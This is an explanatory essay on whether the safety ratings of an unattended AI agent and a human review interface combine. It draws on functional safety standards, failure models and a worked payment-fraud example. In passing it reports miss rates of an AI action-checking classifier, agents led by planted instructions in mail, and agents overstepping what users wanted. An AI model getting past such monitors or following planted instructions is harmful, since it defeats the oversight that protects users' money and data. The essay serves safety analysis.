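# Whether safety ratings compose when autonomous and supervised AI components interact

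## What a safety rating says, and an example to rate

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as opening web pages, editing files or sending messages. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Some agents work while a person watches and approves every step, while others run alone for hours. Companies now combine the two by having an agent work unattended and a person review the results later in a separate program. Each part may have a safety rating from its own developer, based on separate tests, and it is not obvious that the two ratings are enough to determine how safe the combined system is.

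A background agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI's Dots, announced in September 2026, are a current example. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes them as always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer and browser, that keep working after the user leaves and ask for approval before sensitive actions. Programmers also use background agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight that return finished code changes for review by morning.

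That review happens in a supervised interface, the part of the system where a person approves or rejects proposals. The interface usually contains AI too, such as an assistant that sorts the proposals and explains each one. A handoff is the message, summary or file that passes one component's work to the next. A checker is any component (a person, a model or a fixed rule) that can stop a harmful action another component proposes.

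### The payment example

In this example, a company's suppliers sometimes change banks. Overnight, a background agent reads the suppliers' web pages and mail and drafts changes to the payment details on file. In the morning, an assistant shows each draft to a clerk, who approves or rejects it. Once the clerk approves a change, the next payment goes to the new account.

The hazard in the payment system is that money is sent to the wrong account. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, separates a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, from a risk, which combines how likely the hazard is with how bad it would be. The likelihood of this hazard is hard to estimate, partly because a wrong account number can get into a draft in unrelated ways. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the safety checks in the company's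 coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it oversteps while trying to help, it makes an honest mistake about the consequences, it follows instructions that an attacker planted in something it read, or it pursues a goal of its own. The payment agent might misread a genuine invoice, or it might believe a forged letter.

All the figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The agent drafts a harmful change in 1 task in 100. The interface's developer tested the interface on its own by planting wrong account details among ordinary drafts, and the clerk missed 5% of the wrong details.

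The 5% is probably generous. An outside firm ran a coding study for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers missed it 86.4% of the time. A clerk whose whole task is checking bank details may do far better than people approving computer commands, but 5% is still not a pessimistic figure.

### Four things called a safety rating

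The two developers could both truthfully call their half "rated safe" and mean quite different things.

A safety rating could mean an integrity level, which is a grade for how rigorously engineers must meet a safety requirement. The term comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must respond correctly to its inputs to keep people from harm. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of the standard (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel that could rupture. A valve must open in 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and this function must meet SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150. Risk reduction is the factor by which the function cuts the frequency of the harmful event. If a fatal accident would otherwise happen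 about once in 10 years, a function with a risk reduction of 80 makes it about once in 800 years. SIL 1 covers factors above 10 and up to 100, and each further level is ten times as demanding, so SIL 4 covers factors from 10,000 to 100,000.

The level applies to the function (opening the valve in time), not to any piece of equipment. The OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, reprints the official definition, which includes a note that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". When a supplier advertises a SIL 2 system, that properly means the system could support safety functions up to SIL 2. Carmakers use a related scale. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest, and engineers assign them to safety requirements.

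IEC grades rigour as well as failure rates because equipment fails in two ways. Hardware wears out at random, and testers can count those failures. But systems also fail because someone specified them badly, wrote faulty software or made a mistake in maintenance, and IEC says SILs exist because these systematic failures are important. It cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which the specification was the primary cause of 44%. A valve that works exactly as a bad specification describes will pass any test written from that specification. A clerk who misses 5% of planted errors cuts their number by a factor of 20, which is within the numerical range for SIL 1. That alone doesn't make the payment check a SIL 1 function, because SIL 1 also requires evidence about how people specified, built and maintained the check. It's unclear what such evidence would look like for an AI agent, since,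 as Khlaaf points out, a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

A measured failure rate applies only to one component and one set of test cases. For a checker, the usual figure is the miss rate, the share of harmful proposals that it lets through. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. (The second figure is about nine misses, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.) A later test used synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, but not the others. The miss rate across both sets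 was 7%, and Anthropic warns against taking that figure as the miss rate on real traffic. The figures don't conflict, because they were measured on different kinds of cases, and a rating that quotes one of them without naming the test set is close to useless.

Khlaaf likewise argues that every AI safety claim needs a stated operating domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is supposed to work. She compares this to a self-driving car, whose safety on a highway in clear weather is no evidence that it is safe on city streets or in storms.

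AI laboratories publish a third kind of rating, the capability level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, and OpenAI applies them to a model one domain at a time. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model at Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities, it noted that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was at High.

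This scale runs in the opposite direction from SIL. A higher level means a more dangerous ability, so the safeguards have to do more. A low level doesn't show that a model is reliable, since a model could be below High in every domain and still copy account numbers wrongly. The level also applies to any product that uses the model. Dots run on Astra, for example, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to Astra's level in its cybersecurity entry for Dots.

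The fourth is the permission mode, which is a product setting. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* defines it, for Claude Code, by the actions that the agent can take in a session without asking first. In Manual mode the agent can only read without asking. In auto mode it can do everything without asking, with the classifier checking in the background. Another mode, bypassPermissions, removes nearly all the checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. The mode is a setting for one session, and the user can change it with a keystroke halfway through. On several plans auto mode has been the starting mode since August 2026, and the documentation includes a warning that it "does not guarantee safety". A mode does not show how often the agent goes wrong, though people may mistake a cautious-sounding one for a safety grade. It also does not determine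 how much damage an action could do once it runs, which depends on how well the agent's computer is isolated from everything else.

In the payment example the four ratings attach to four different things:

| Rating | What it belongs to | What it holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity level | The requirement that no payment goes to a wrong account | The operating conditions and period in the requirement |
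| Measured miss rate | The clerk, working with the assistant | Errors like the planted ones, under the conditions of the test |
| Capability level | The model inside the agent, and separately the model inside the assistant | One domain, such as cybersecurity |
| Permission mode | The settings of the agent's overnight session | Until someone changes them |

### What it would mean for ratings to compose

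Ratings compose if the rating of the whole can be worked out from the ratings of its parts. Weight composes, for example, because the weights of a machine's parts add up to the weight of the machine. For safety ratings to compose, the parts must at least have ratings of the same kind, since a permission mode can't be multiplied by a capability level.

A second obstacle is that one part's rating can depend on another part that nobody has measured. OpenAI tested Dots with simulated mail, using attacks designed to make them disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. Each of 100 runs contained 500 emails, 166 of them attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded, which is a strong result for the agent. In the traces OpenAI inspected, Dots commonly flagged the suspicious request, held back the risky action and notified or asked the user. A careful agent should do this,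 but it leaves the decision to a person, and the test did not measure how well that person decides.

If, however, both halves of the payment system have ratings of the same kind, there are at least three possible rules for combining them.

The most cautious rule is that the whole is as good as its weakest part. *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, from the industrial control equipment maker Omron, applies a version of this to safety integrity levels (SILs). It says that a subsystem's SIL capability sets the highest level anyone can claim for a safety function that uses it. This is only an upper limit. Omron's *Suppliers Are Quoting That Their Products Conform To IEC 61508* says that buying only parts quoted at the right SIL is not enough to comply with the standard, because the parts have to meet the target in combination. The rule also needs a common scale. The payment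 agent's 1 in 100 is a share of all tasks, while the clerk's 5% is a share of harmful drafts, so the higher figure doesn't make the clerk the weaker part.

Another rule is that failure rates multiply. If harm requires two failures, the chance of harm is the chance of one times the chance of the other. Anthropic reasons similarly about Claude Code, where an attack hidden in a web page must get past a probe that scans what the agent reads, and then past a classifier that checks what the agent does. Anthropic considers getting past both "significantly harder than either alone" because the classifier never receives the text that misled the agent. It doesn't give a failure rate for the two combined.

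Under the most permissive rule, two lower-rated parts can together receive a higher rating. Functional safety engineers call this decomposition, and carmakers use it under certain conditions. ISO's definition allows engineers to split a safety requirement into redundant ones with lower ASILs, provided the elements meeting them are sufficiently independent. Roughly, this means neither element's failure causes the other to fail, and no single cause makes both fail.

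Applied to the payment system, the weakest-part rule would hold the whole down to the level of its less trustworthy half, and decomposition could lift it above both halves. Multiplication gives an actual number:

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$$

Out of 10,000 tasks, 100 produce a harmful draft, and the clerk approves 5 of those, or one wrong change in every 2,000 tasks.

It's a tempting answer, and there is nothing wrong with multiplying as such. The chance that a task ends in harm is exactly

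$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harmful draft}) \times P(\text{clerk misses it} \mid \text{harmful draft from this agent}).$$

The second factor is the conditional miss rate, which is how often the clerk misses the errors that reach the interface from this agent. The interface test instead measured how often the clerk missed errors that the testers made up. Putting 0.05 into the formula assumes that the clerk misses this agent's errors no more often than the planted ones. If the clerk misses half of them, the answer becomes 1 in 200. If the clerk misses them all, the answer is 1 in 100, which is the agent's rate without the morning check. The agent's errors might also be easier to catch than the planted ones, in which case the system is safer than 1 in 2,000. Neither developer can tell which of these is true, because the agent's developer tested without the clerk and the interface's developer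 tested without the agent.

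## Applying the integrity-level rules of functional safety

Of the four kinds of rating, only the integrity level has published rules for combining parts. To use them, an assessor first has to decide whether the supervised interface is a checker that can stop a wrong draft or just the next stage that every draft passes through on its way to the bank. Only a checker can justify holding the agent to a lower level, but the two can look identical on screen, with the same list of drafts and the same approve button.

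### A link in a chain, or a checker

A fault tree shows the difference. It is a diagram that starts from the harm and works down to the causes. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough, while under an AND gate all of them have to occur together. If the interface only passes drafts along, the tree for the payment system is:

```
CHAIN
A payment goes to a wrong account
└── OR
    ├── The agent drafts a wrong account
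    └── The interface turns a right account into a wrong one
```

If the interface contains a working check, the tree is:

```
CHECKER
A payment goes to a wrong account
└── OR
    ├── AND
    │   ├── The agent drafts a wrong account
    │   └── The check lets it through
    └── The software after the check alters the account,
        or pays without waiting for the check
```

In the chain, the interface makes the system slightly less safe, because it adds a cause of harm and removes none. In the checker tree, the agent's error no longer causes harm by itself. The tree's last branch, which is easy to forget, is the program that writes the approved change into the supplier file. It can still send money to the wrong place, however good the check is.

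An AND gate for a person with an approve button helps only if that person's check can come out differently for wrong accounts than for right ones. If the clerk can't tell them apart, "the check lets it through" is always true, and the tree reduces to the chain.

Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, work through the same choice for a car. A function starts an electric motor based on signals from several sensors, and starting it at the wrong moment is an ASIL D hazard. Each sensor measures something different, and a fault in any one of them could start the motor, so every sensor inherits ASIL D. The circuit that drives the motor doesn't inherit it, because this type of motor needs three precisely timed signals, which a broken circuit couldn't produce by accident. A part's level therefore depends on whether its failure could cause the harm, not on its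 position in the chain.

They then add a safety mechanism. The motor is dangerous only above a certain speed, so a second sensor and new software block it above that speed. This puts an AND gate into the tree, but Favaro and Piovesan stress that adding the mechanism doesn't by itself change any part's level, because the engineers first have to meet the conditions for decomposition.

### The decomposition table and its conditions

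ISO sets out decomposition in Part 9 of its road-vehicle standard, which permits these splits, or stricter ones:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets records the level of the original safety goal. QM stands for quality management and means the developer's ordinary quality process can be enough. Microchip's *Rationale*, a chipmaker's guide to the standards, prints the same table. Engineers can also split a requirement more than once. In ISO's example, a D requirement becomes C(D) and A(D), and the C(D) requirement then becomes B(D) and A(D).

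The conditions are harder to meet than the table suggests. The most demanding is in the 2011 edition: "Each decomposed safety requirement shall comply with the initial safety requirement by itself." Two elements that each meet only part of the requirement don't qualify. Suppose one program checks that an account number has the right format and another checks that the supplier exists. Both would pass a thief's valid account under a real supplier's name. Neither meets the requirement that payments reach the right account, so the company can't split that requirement between them.

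The two elements must also be sufficiently independent; otherwise, ISO requires both to keep the original level. Duplicates are generally not independent enough, since two copies of one program contain the same mistakes. Engineers can lower the level of duplicates only if an analysis shows that they are sufficiently independent or that their shared failures lead to a safe state. Under this rule, if a second copy of an AI model reviews the first copy's work, the developer can't lower the level of either copy without such an analysis, even though the reviewer may catch some mistakes.

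When an integrity level is split between a working function and the safety mechanism that guards it, ISO recommends giving the mechanism the higher of the two levels, on the grounds that mechanisms are usually smaller and simpler. Decomposition generally doesn't apply to an element that selects or switches between channels. In the payment system, the software that releases or holds a payment after the check does a similar job, so it should keep the original level.

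Sometimes switching an element off would not prevent the harm, as with a car's steering. In those cases, engineers must show that enough of the independent elements will keep working. This is less of a problem for the payment system, which can hold a doubtful payment, usually with no worse result than paying a supplier late.

### The one-step limit in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 grades an individual element by its systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. As Reeve (2014) explains in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, the grade measures confidence that the element's protection against systematic failures in one stated function is good enough for the SIL of the same number. The grade holds only if the user follows the element's safety manual. Reeve gives the example of a temperature sensor with SC 2 for measuring temperatures from 0 to 100 °C with a given accuracy. The grade does not apply to that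 sensor in a furnace.

When engineers arrange elements so that each backs up the others, they rate the combination by taking the lowest systematic capability (SC) among the elements and adding one. Two SC 1 elements give SC 2, and three SC 2 elements give SC 3. The increase is limited to one level however many elements the engineers add. They can claim it only if the elements are sufficiently independent, which they have to justify with an analysis of common causes of failure.

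Microchip adds that engineers can use an element in this way only once, so they can't combine two SC 1 pairs into an SC 2 pair and then claim SC 3. ISO does allow repeated splitting. Its B + B = D rule rises two letters, but this is also a single step under Microchip's comparison of the two scales, which uses hourly rates of dangerous failure to place ASIL B and C beside SIL 3, and ASIL D beside SIL 4.

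### When parts of different levels share a system

Most systems contain parts that aren't meant as safety measures. The assistant in the payment interface, for instance, may also sort the clerk's mail. ISO covers such mixtures with a separate rule, called coexistence. If parts of different levels share an element, all of them take the highest level unless the developer shows freedom from interference, meaning that no failure in a lower-level part can spread to a higher-level one and violate a safety requirement.

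*Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics manufacturers' association ZVEI, describes the two ways to comply. In a "Maximum ASIL Design", developers build everything to the highest level, including the parts with no safety role. In a "Mixed ASIL Design", they build each part to its own level and separate the parts with barriers built to the highest level. Without either, the weakest-part rule applies again, and the integrity of the whole can't exceed that of its lowest-rated part.

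For a product that contains a large language model, the maximum design is probably out of reach, because the company would have to bring the model itself up to the highest level. That leaves barriers. ZVEI names three routes by which one piece of car software can disturb another, and all three have rough counterparts in the payment system:

- Memory: one program overwrites another's data. The agent might have permission to edit the record that the check relies on.
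- Timing: one program blocks another from running. The agent might submit so many drafts that the check times out, and a badly built system might then pay anyway.
- Communication: a message arrives damaged, late or not at all. The assistant might drop a digit when it copies the account number.

ZVEI also covers safety data that must pass through software with a low integrity level. One remedy is a plausibility check, in which the receiving program compares the value with other sources or with earlier values. A car might reject a speed reading that drops instantly to zero. New bank account details are harder to check this way, because a genuine change of bank also produces details that don't match the old ones.

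Freedom from interference is a weaker property than sufficient independence. As the certification company exida explains, it concerns only cascading failures, where one part's failure makes another fail. Two parts that are free from interference can still fail together from a shared cause. So a barrier between the agent and the check may satisfy the coexistence rule without being enough for decomposition.

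### Why B plus B is not a multiplication

Multiplying the failure probabilities of independent channels is correct for random breakdowns, but it can't be where the levels in the table come from. Microchip explains decomposition partly through this multiplication, and a first-time reader of the table may likewise take B(D) + B(D) to mean that two fairly reliable parts will rarely fail together, so the pair is very reliable.

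A SIL 2 function reduces risk by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If two such functions were independent and their factors multiplied, together they would reduce risk by a factor of 10,000 to 1,000,000, which is SIL 4 or better. The IEC rule allows SC 3 at most. A third element would multiply the factor again, but the rule gives no further credit for it.

The rule is stricter because it deals with systematic failures. The events that lead to them are hard to predict, so in Reeve's account nobody can assign a rate to these failures. SC 2 has no failure probability to multiply. It reflects how thoroughly the developers worked to avoid mistakes and to limit the effects of any that remained.

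Unlike a worn-out part, a design mistake takes effect in every unit built to that design whenever the triggering input arrives. A second element helps if its developers made different mistakes, which is why the standards put much more weight on independence than on the number of elements. Giving each element a lower integrity level is best understood as an engineering judgement that, when two really different designs guard against the same harm, each team can do somewhat less to find its own mistakes.

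Decomposition under the ISO standard does not change the numerical targets for random hardware failures, so after engineers split a D requirement into two B(D) requirements, the hardware still has to meet the targets for D. Favaro and Piovesan list ten common misconceptions, including the beliefs that decomposition lowers these targets and that it is mainly about random failures.

Companies also apply decomposition in different ways, some of them not fully consistent with its intent, according to D'Ambrosio and Debouk (2013). In *ASIL Decomposition: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, they draw on their part in developing the standard, call the result "modified" ASIL algebra, and suggest two reasons for it. Carmakers have to divide a system among suppliers and give each one its own requirements, and designers like to build from the bottom up, adding together components that already have "some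 notion of ASIL" to reach a target.

A company that buys an agent and an approval interface, each rated safe, and connects them is building from the bottom up. Under ISO's method, engineers instead start with one requirement for the whole system and check whether each part could meet it alone. A component's existing grade doesn't show that it could, because its supplier may have earned the grade for a different function. IEC's rule starts from graded parts, but each grade belongs to a stated function used under stated conditions, so a grade earned for a different function would be just as serious a problem.

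### The payment check, rated twice

Neither standard was written for bank transfers, so the company can apply their reasoning only by analogy. Suppose it assigns level D to the requirement that no payment goes to an account the supplier doesn't own.

In the first design, the clerk sees only the agent's summary. The agent reads a letter that appears to come from a supplier, then writes a summary saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving the new account number. The summary contains a real supplier's name, a valid account number and an ordinary reason for the change, and it looks the same whether the letter is genuine or forged.

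The clerk couldn't meet the requirement alone, because every fact on the screen came through the agent. The clerk and the agent also aren't independent, since the agent's error leads the clerk to approve. The company therefore can't split the requirement between them, and the agent has to meet it at level D. An agent that drafts a harmful change in 1 task in 100 falls far short of that level. Adding a second model, or a second clerk who reads the same summary, wouldn't justify a split.

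The clerk in this design might stop some wrong payments, such as one to an account in a country where the supplier has never traded. The 5% miss rate could even be accurate for errors of that sort. Stopping these payments is a good reason to keep the morning check, but the check still gets no credit under the integrity-level rules, which require an element that could prevent the harm without the other element's help.

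In the second design, the company keeps its own register of supplier accounts. When a supplier changes banks, an employee calls the number in the signed contract, confirms the new account and enters it. The agent can't write to the register. A fixed rule checks the account in every draft against the register and holds the payment unless they match. Even if the agent drafted payments to a random account every night, the rule would hold them.

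Here the company can argue for D(D) + QM(D), with the fixed rule at D and the agent at QM. Favaro and Piovesan reach the same split for their motor. A small programmable chip, with its own clock and power supply and no operating system, disables the motor above the speed threshold. The chip is assigned ASIL D, while the main processor and its software are assigned QM. They estimate that such a chip costs a tenth as much as a full processor.

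A strict assessor might object even to this split. ISO requires each half to meet the requirement by itself, and an agent that is wrong once in 100 tasks arguably doesn't do so at any level. It seems cleaner not to decompose at all and to assign the whole requirement, at D, to the fixed rule. The company then relies on coexistence by showing that the agent can't interfere with the rule, the register or the software that releases payments. Either way, the system can reach D, and the agent's own safety rating contributes almost nothing.

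The argument depends on details that a diagram can easily omit. The register and the draft share a source if the employee takes the phone number from the suspicious letter, or if the agent fills in the register from the mail it reads. The call procedure, the register and the release software also need to meet level D, which is hard for an ordinary accounts department to achieve.

The company could have the clerk compare the draft with the register instead of using a fixed rule. The clerk would then be a real checker, but a clerk can't have an ASIL because integrity levels grade how developers build equipment. Carmakers account for people earlier, when they set the level. ISO derives an ASIL from how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability).

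*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system. No driver can overcome an extreme steering movement, so a simple limiter prevents it, and the limiter must meet ASIL D. The driver can probably correct a moderate drift, so preventing it usually needs only QM. By analogy, a clerk with access to the register might justify a lower level for the whole payment requirement. The company shouldn't then count the same clerk as one half of a decomposition.

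### Can a learned model hold an integrity level?

A more basic objection to giving the agent any integrity level is that these levels prescribe development methods, many of which developers can't apply to a learned model. In the lifecycle Reeve describes, developers write requirements, derive a design from them and verify each phase, using more effective techniques at the higher SILs. A language model has no such design to review, for the reason Khlaaf gives. IEC also accepts evidence that an element is proven in use, but such evidence is hard to collect for a model that its developer keeps replacing.

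Werling and colleagues describe the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 driving system, which lets the driver look away in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They point out that ISO 26262 assumes developers fix every error they find. A vision system might have to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. Current systems can't do this with certainty, and enough testing will always turn up another miss. Likewise, enough testing of an agent that reads invoices will always turn up another mistake.

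Such a miss may also fall outside the standard. The 2018 edition of Part 9 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, and ISO states that it does not address nominal performance, which is roughly how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. An agent that misreads a smudged digit may be working as its developers built it. Newer guidance on AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, doesn't resolve this. According to Werling and colleagues, it doesn't vary its methods by integrity level, so "ASIL D neural network" has no agreed meaning under that guidance.

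Engineers have tried to apply decomposition to learned components anyway. In *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sari and Reuss (2019) considered the whole path from cameras and other sensors to the algorithms that make driving decisions. They proposed extending dependent failure analysis (DFA) to cover technological shortcomings as well as faults.

BMW tried to use the rule in a product. In the simplified version that Werling and colleagues present, three neural networks detect obstacles, one each for radar, camera and lidar (a laser sensor). The developers train them on separate datasets. The car brakes if at least two channels request an emergency stop. It would be hard to make the channels much more diverse, and Werling and colleagues say this diversity keeps a software or hardware error in one channel from affecting the car's response.

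Yet BMW had to keep all three channels at their original level, ASIL B in the example, because each network sometimes misses an obstacle and so can't meet the original requirement by itself. The team used statistics to show that the combined system was safe enough, a method that comes up again for the payment system. They want a revised standard to let engineers check the conditions for decomposition numerically, but they concede that the industry would first have to agree on the assumptions.

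This is the most useful precedent for AI agents. Redundant learned components can make a system much safer, and a careful developer can produce evidence that they do. But the developer can't currently use that evidence to justify lower integrity levels for the components, at least on BMW's reading of the 2018 text.

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* and try to build the redundancy into a single model. A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. In their concept, separate encoders turn the data from each sensor into a common internal representation, which later layers combine. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder still supplies usable information. The paper compares the separate encoders to independent redundant subsystems, and the combining step to the voting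 in traditional safety designs.

The comparison with voting is doubtful. Every signal passes through the shared layers, so a fault there can defeat all the encoders at once. BMW's voter is a simple component that engineers can inspect, while the shared layers are a learned network. The implementation in the paper merges the signals even earlier. It projects the lidar data onto the camera's image plane, and one vision network then processes the combined data. Kirchner and colleagues leave the verification of independence to future work and report no test results. The design might well cope better with a broken camera, but that would not show that the encoders are sufficiently independent.

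A developer can also concede the objection and assign the integrity level to something other than the model. The steering limiter, the chip that disables the motor and the fixed rule for payments all work this way. Each is simple enough to build with traditional methods and prevents the harm whatever the complicated part does. This approach requires a rule that somebody can write. It is easy to write a rule that the account must match the register, but no such rule exists for checking that legal advice is sound or that code contains no security flaws. For tasks like those, an assessor may have to give up on integrity-level credit and rely on measured performance.

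ISO is revising the standard, but it's unclear whether the revision will help. The 2018 edition of Part 9, which contains the decomposition rules, remains in force. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) listed artificial intelligence among the topics for the third edition and gave 2027 as the earliest expected publication date. According to ISO's project record, Part 8, on supporting processes, went out as a draft standard for a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. Part 9 was further behind, with comments on its second working draft closing on 3 March 2026. The published scope of ISO's draft still includes decomposition and coexistence, and still excludes nominal performance.

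## Finding causes that make both components fail

Engineers carry out a dependent failure analysis (DFA) to show that two elements are sufficiently independent. ISO covers DFA in a clause of Part 9 and an annex. Engineers look for both common-cause failures and cascading failures. In the payment system, a forged letter that fools both the agent and the clerk is a common cause. If the agent misreads a genuine letter and its summary then misleads the clerk, that is a cascade.

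### The analysis, adapted to AI components

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They attribute a common-cause failure to a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic reason a component fails, such as a calibration mistake. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to that cause, such as one operator calibrating every level sensor on a vessel. Engineers can address either one to make these failures less likely. A company can't stop criminals from forging letters, but it can remove the coupling by letting the clerk base the decision about a change on something other than the letter.

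An assessor can adapt the procedure in the *Safety Analysis Guidelines* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source software project for cars. The analyst checks each part of the architecture against a list of failure initiators (possible sources of dependent failure) and records each one that applies. An analyst who can't apply the analysis must document why.

Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators* lists shared resources such as libraries and configuration data, faulty messages between the elements, information that both elements take from one source, and interference such as one program using up another's memory. If engineers rely on decomposition, the list also covers shared development history, including the same tools, staff, and social and cultural background. According to a note in the list, a shared library matters only if both the function and its safety mechanism use it, which limits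 the work.

For an AI system, the assessor can list everything that the agent and the interface share, then ask of each item whether one fault in it could produce a harmful draft and also get that draft past the check. Some possible answers for the payment system are:

| Shared item | One fault that could defeat both | A way to break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model takes a certain style of forged letter for a genuine one, both as agent and as assistant | Use a fixed rule, or a model whose errors the company has compared with the agent's |
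| Developer and training data | Two different models learned the same wrong account-number format for one country | Check the format with ordinary software |
| Retrieved documents | Both read the forged letter | Check against the company's own register |
| Prompt | Both prompts come from a template that treats mail from a known address as verified | Have different people write the two prompts |
| Memory | The agent stores a false note that the supplier confirmed the account, and the assistant reads it | Give the check a memory that the agent can't edit |
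| Tools | Both use a search tool that returns an outdated supplier record | Give the check its own way of looking up suppliers |
| Infrastructure | An overloaded server cuts documents short, so neither sees the fraud warning on the last page | Hold the payment if a document is incomplete |

Hauge and colleagues describe an incident similar to the one in the last row. During a fire, several emergency valves closed too slowly. All of them took hydraulic power from the same unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. A diagram with one box per valve would not have shown that the valves shared this unit.

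Nearly every fault in the table can also defeat a clerk who reads only what the assistant displays.

### Putting a number on shared causes

A list of shared causes doesn't show how often they strike. The usual way to estimate this in functional safety is the beta-factor model. Suppose two components should each stop the same harm, and each fails on a share $p$ of cases. The model assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of those failures come from a common cause that defeats both components, and that the rest are independent:

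$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the joint failure rate is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the common-cause term. Multiplying the two components' failure rates would give 0.0001, so a 10% share of common-cause failures makes joint failure about eleven times as frequent as that calculation predicts.

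The values of $\beta$ used in industry vary a lot. IEC 61508 determines $\beta$ with a checklist of about 40 questions, with one range for logic units and another for sensors and valves. Humphreys's older scoring method allows a much wider range. Hauge and colleagues instead estimated $\beta$ from failures in the field.

| Source of β | Range | Joint failures per 10,000 cases at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
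| IEC checklist, logic units | 0.5–5% | 1.5–5.9 |
| IEC checklist, sensors and valves | 1–10% | 2.0–10.8 |
| Humphreys' method | 0.01–30% | 1.0–30.5 |
| Hauge and colleagues, by equipment group | 11–20% | 11.8–20.6 |

The field values are two to four times the 5–7% in the handbook the industry had been using, so many earlier calculations for redundant equipment were probably too optimistic. The field values are also rough. Among the level sensors, 54 had a dangerous failure that no automatic test had detected, and 13 of those failures occurred in three shared events. $\beta$ is 13%, 18% or 24%, depending on how one counts an event in which nine sensors fail at once.

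Nobody has a comparable table for AI components, and applying one of these values to them would be a guess. The field data also exclude cascading failures as far as possible, which is a serious gap for a system built around a handoff.

### When some cases are hard for everyone

The beta-factor model treats all cases alike. Eckhardt and Lee developed a different model in the 1980s for separately written versions of a program, and it starts from the observation that some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a version fails on case $x$. Suppose that on any single case the two versions fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all cases gives

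$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where $p$ is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, so in practice joint failure is always more frequent than multiplication predicts.

The difference can be enormous. Suppose 99% of cases are easy, with a failure chance of 0.001, and 1% are hard, with a failure chance of 0.9. Each version then fails on about 1% of cases overall, and multiplying gives 0.0001. The actual figure is

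$$0.99 \times 0.001^2 + 0.01 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.0081.$$

That is 81 times as high. When one version fails, the other fails with probability 0.81, because the first failure almost always means the case was hard. In the beta-factor model, $\beta$ would be about 0.81, far above any value in the industrial table.

Nothing passes between the versions in this example, and no shared server or library breaks. An assessor could check every shared resource on the list and find nothing wrong, even though the two components fail together most of the time.

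An agent and its checker do different jobs, so they needn't find the same cases hard. If $a(x)$ is the chance that the agent drafts a harmful change on case $x$ and $m(x)$ is the chance that the check would miss it, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = E[a]\,E[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(a, m).$$

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by different methods. The covariance can then be negative, which means that both versions fail together less often than the product of their failure rates predicts. This is the best argument for the company's register of supplier accounts. A skilful forgery is hard to detect for any component that reads letters, but it doesn't affect a rule that compares two account numbers.

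### Programmers and coding agents

The classic evidence comes from an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986. They tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, without communicating, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry, caused most of these shared failures.

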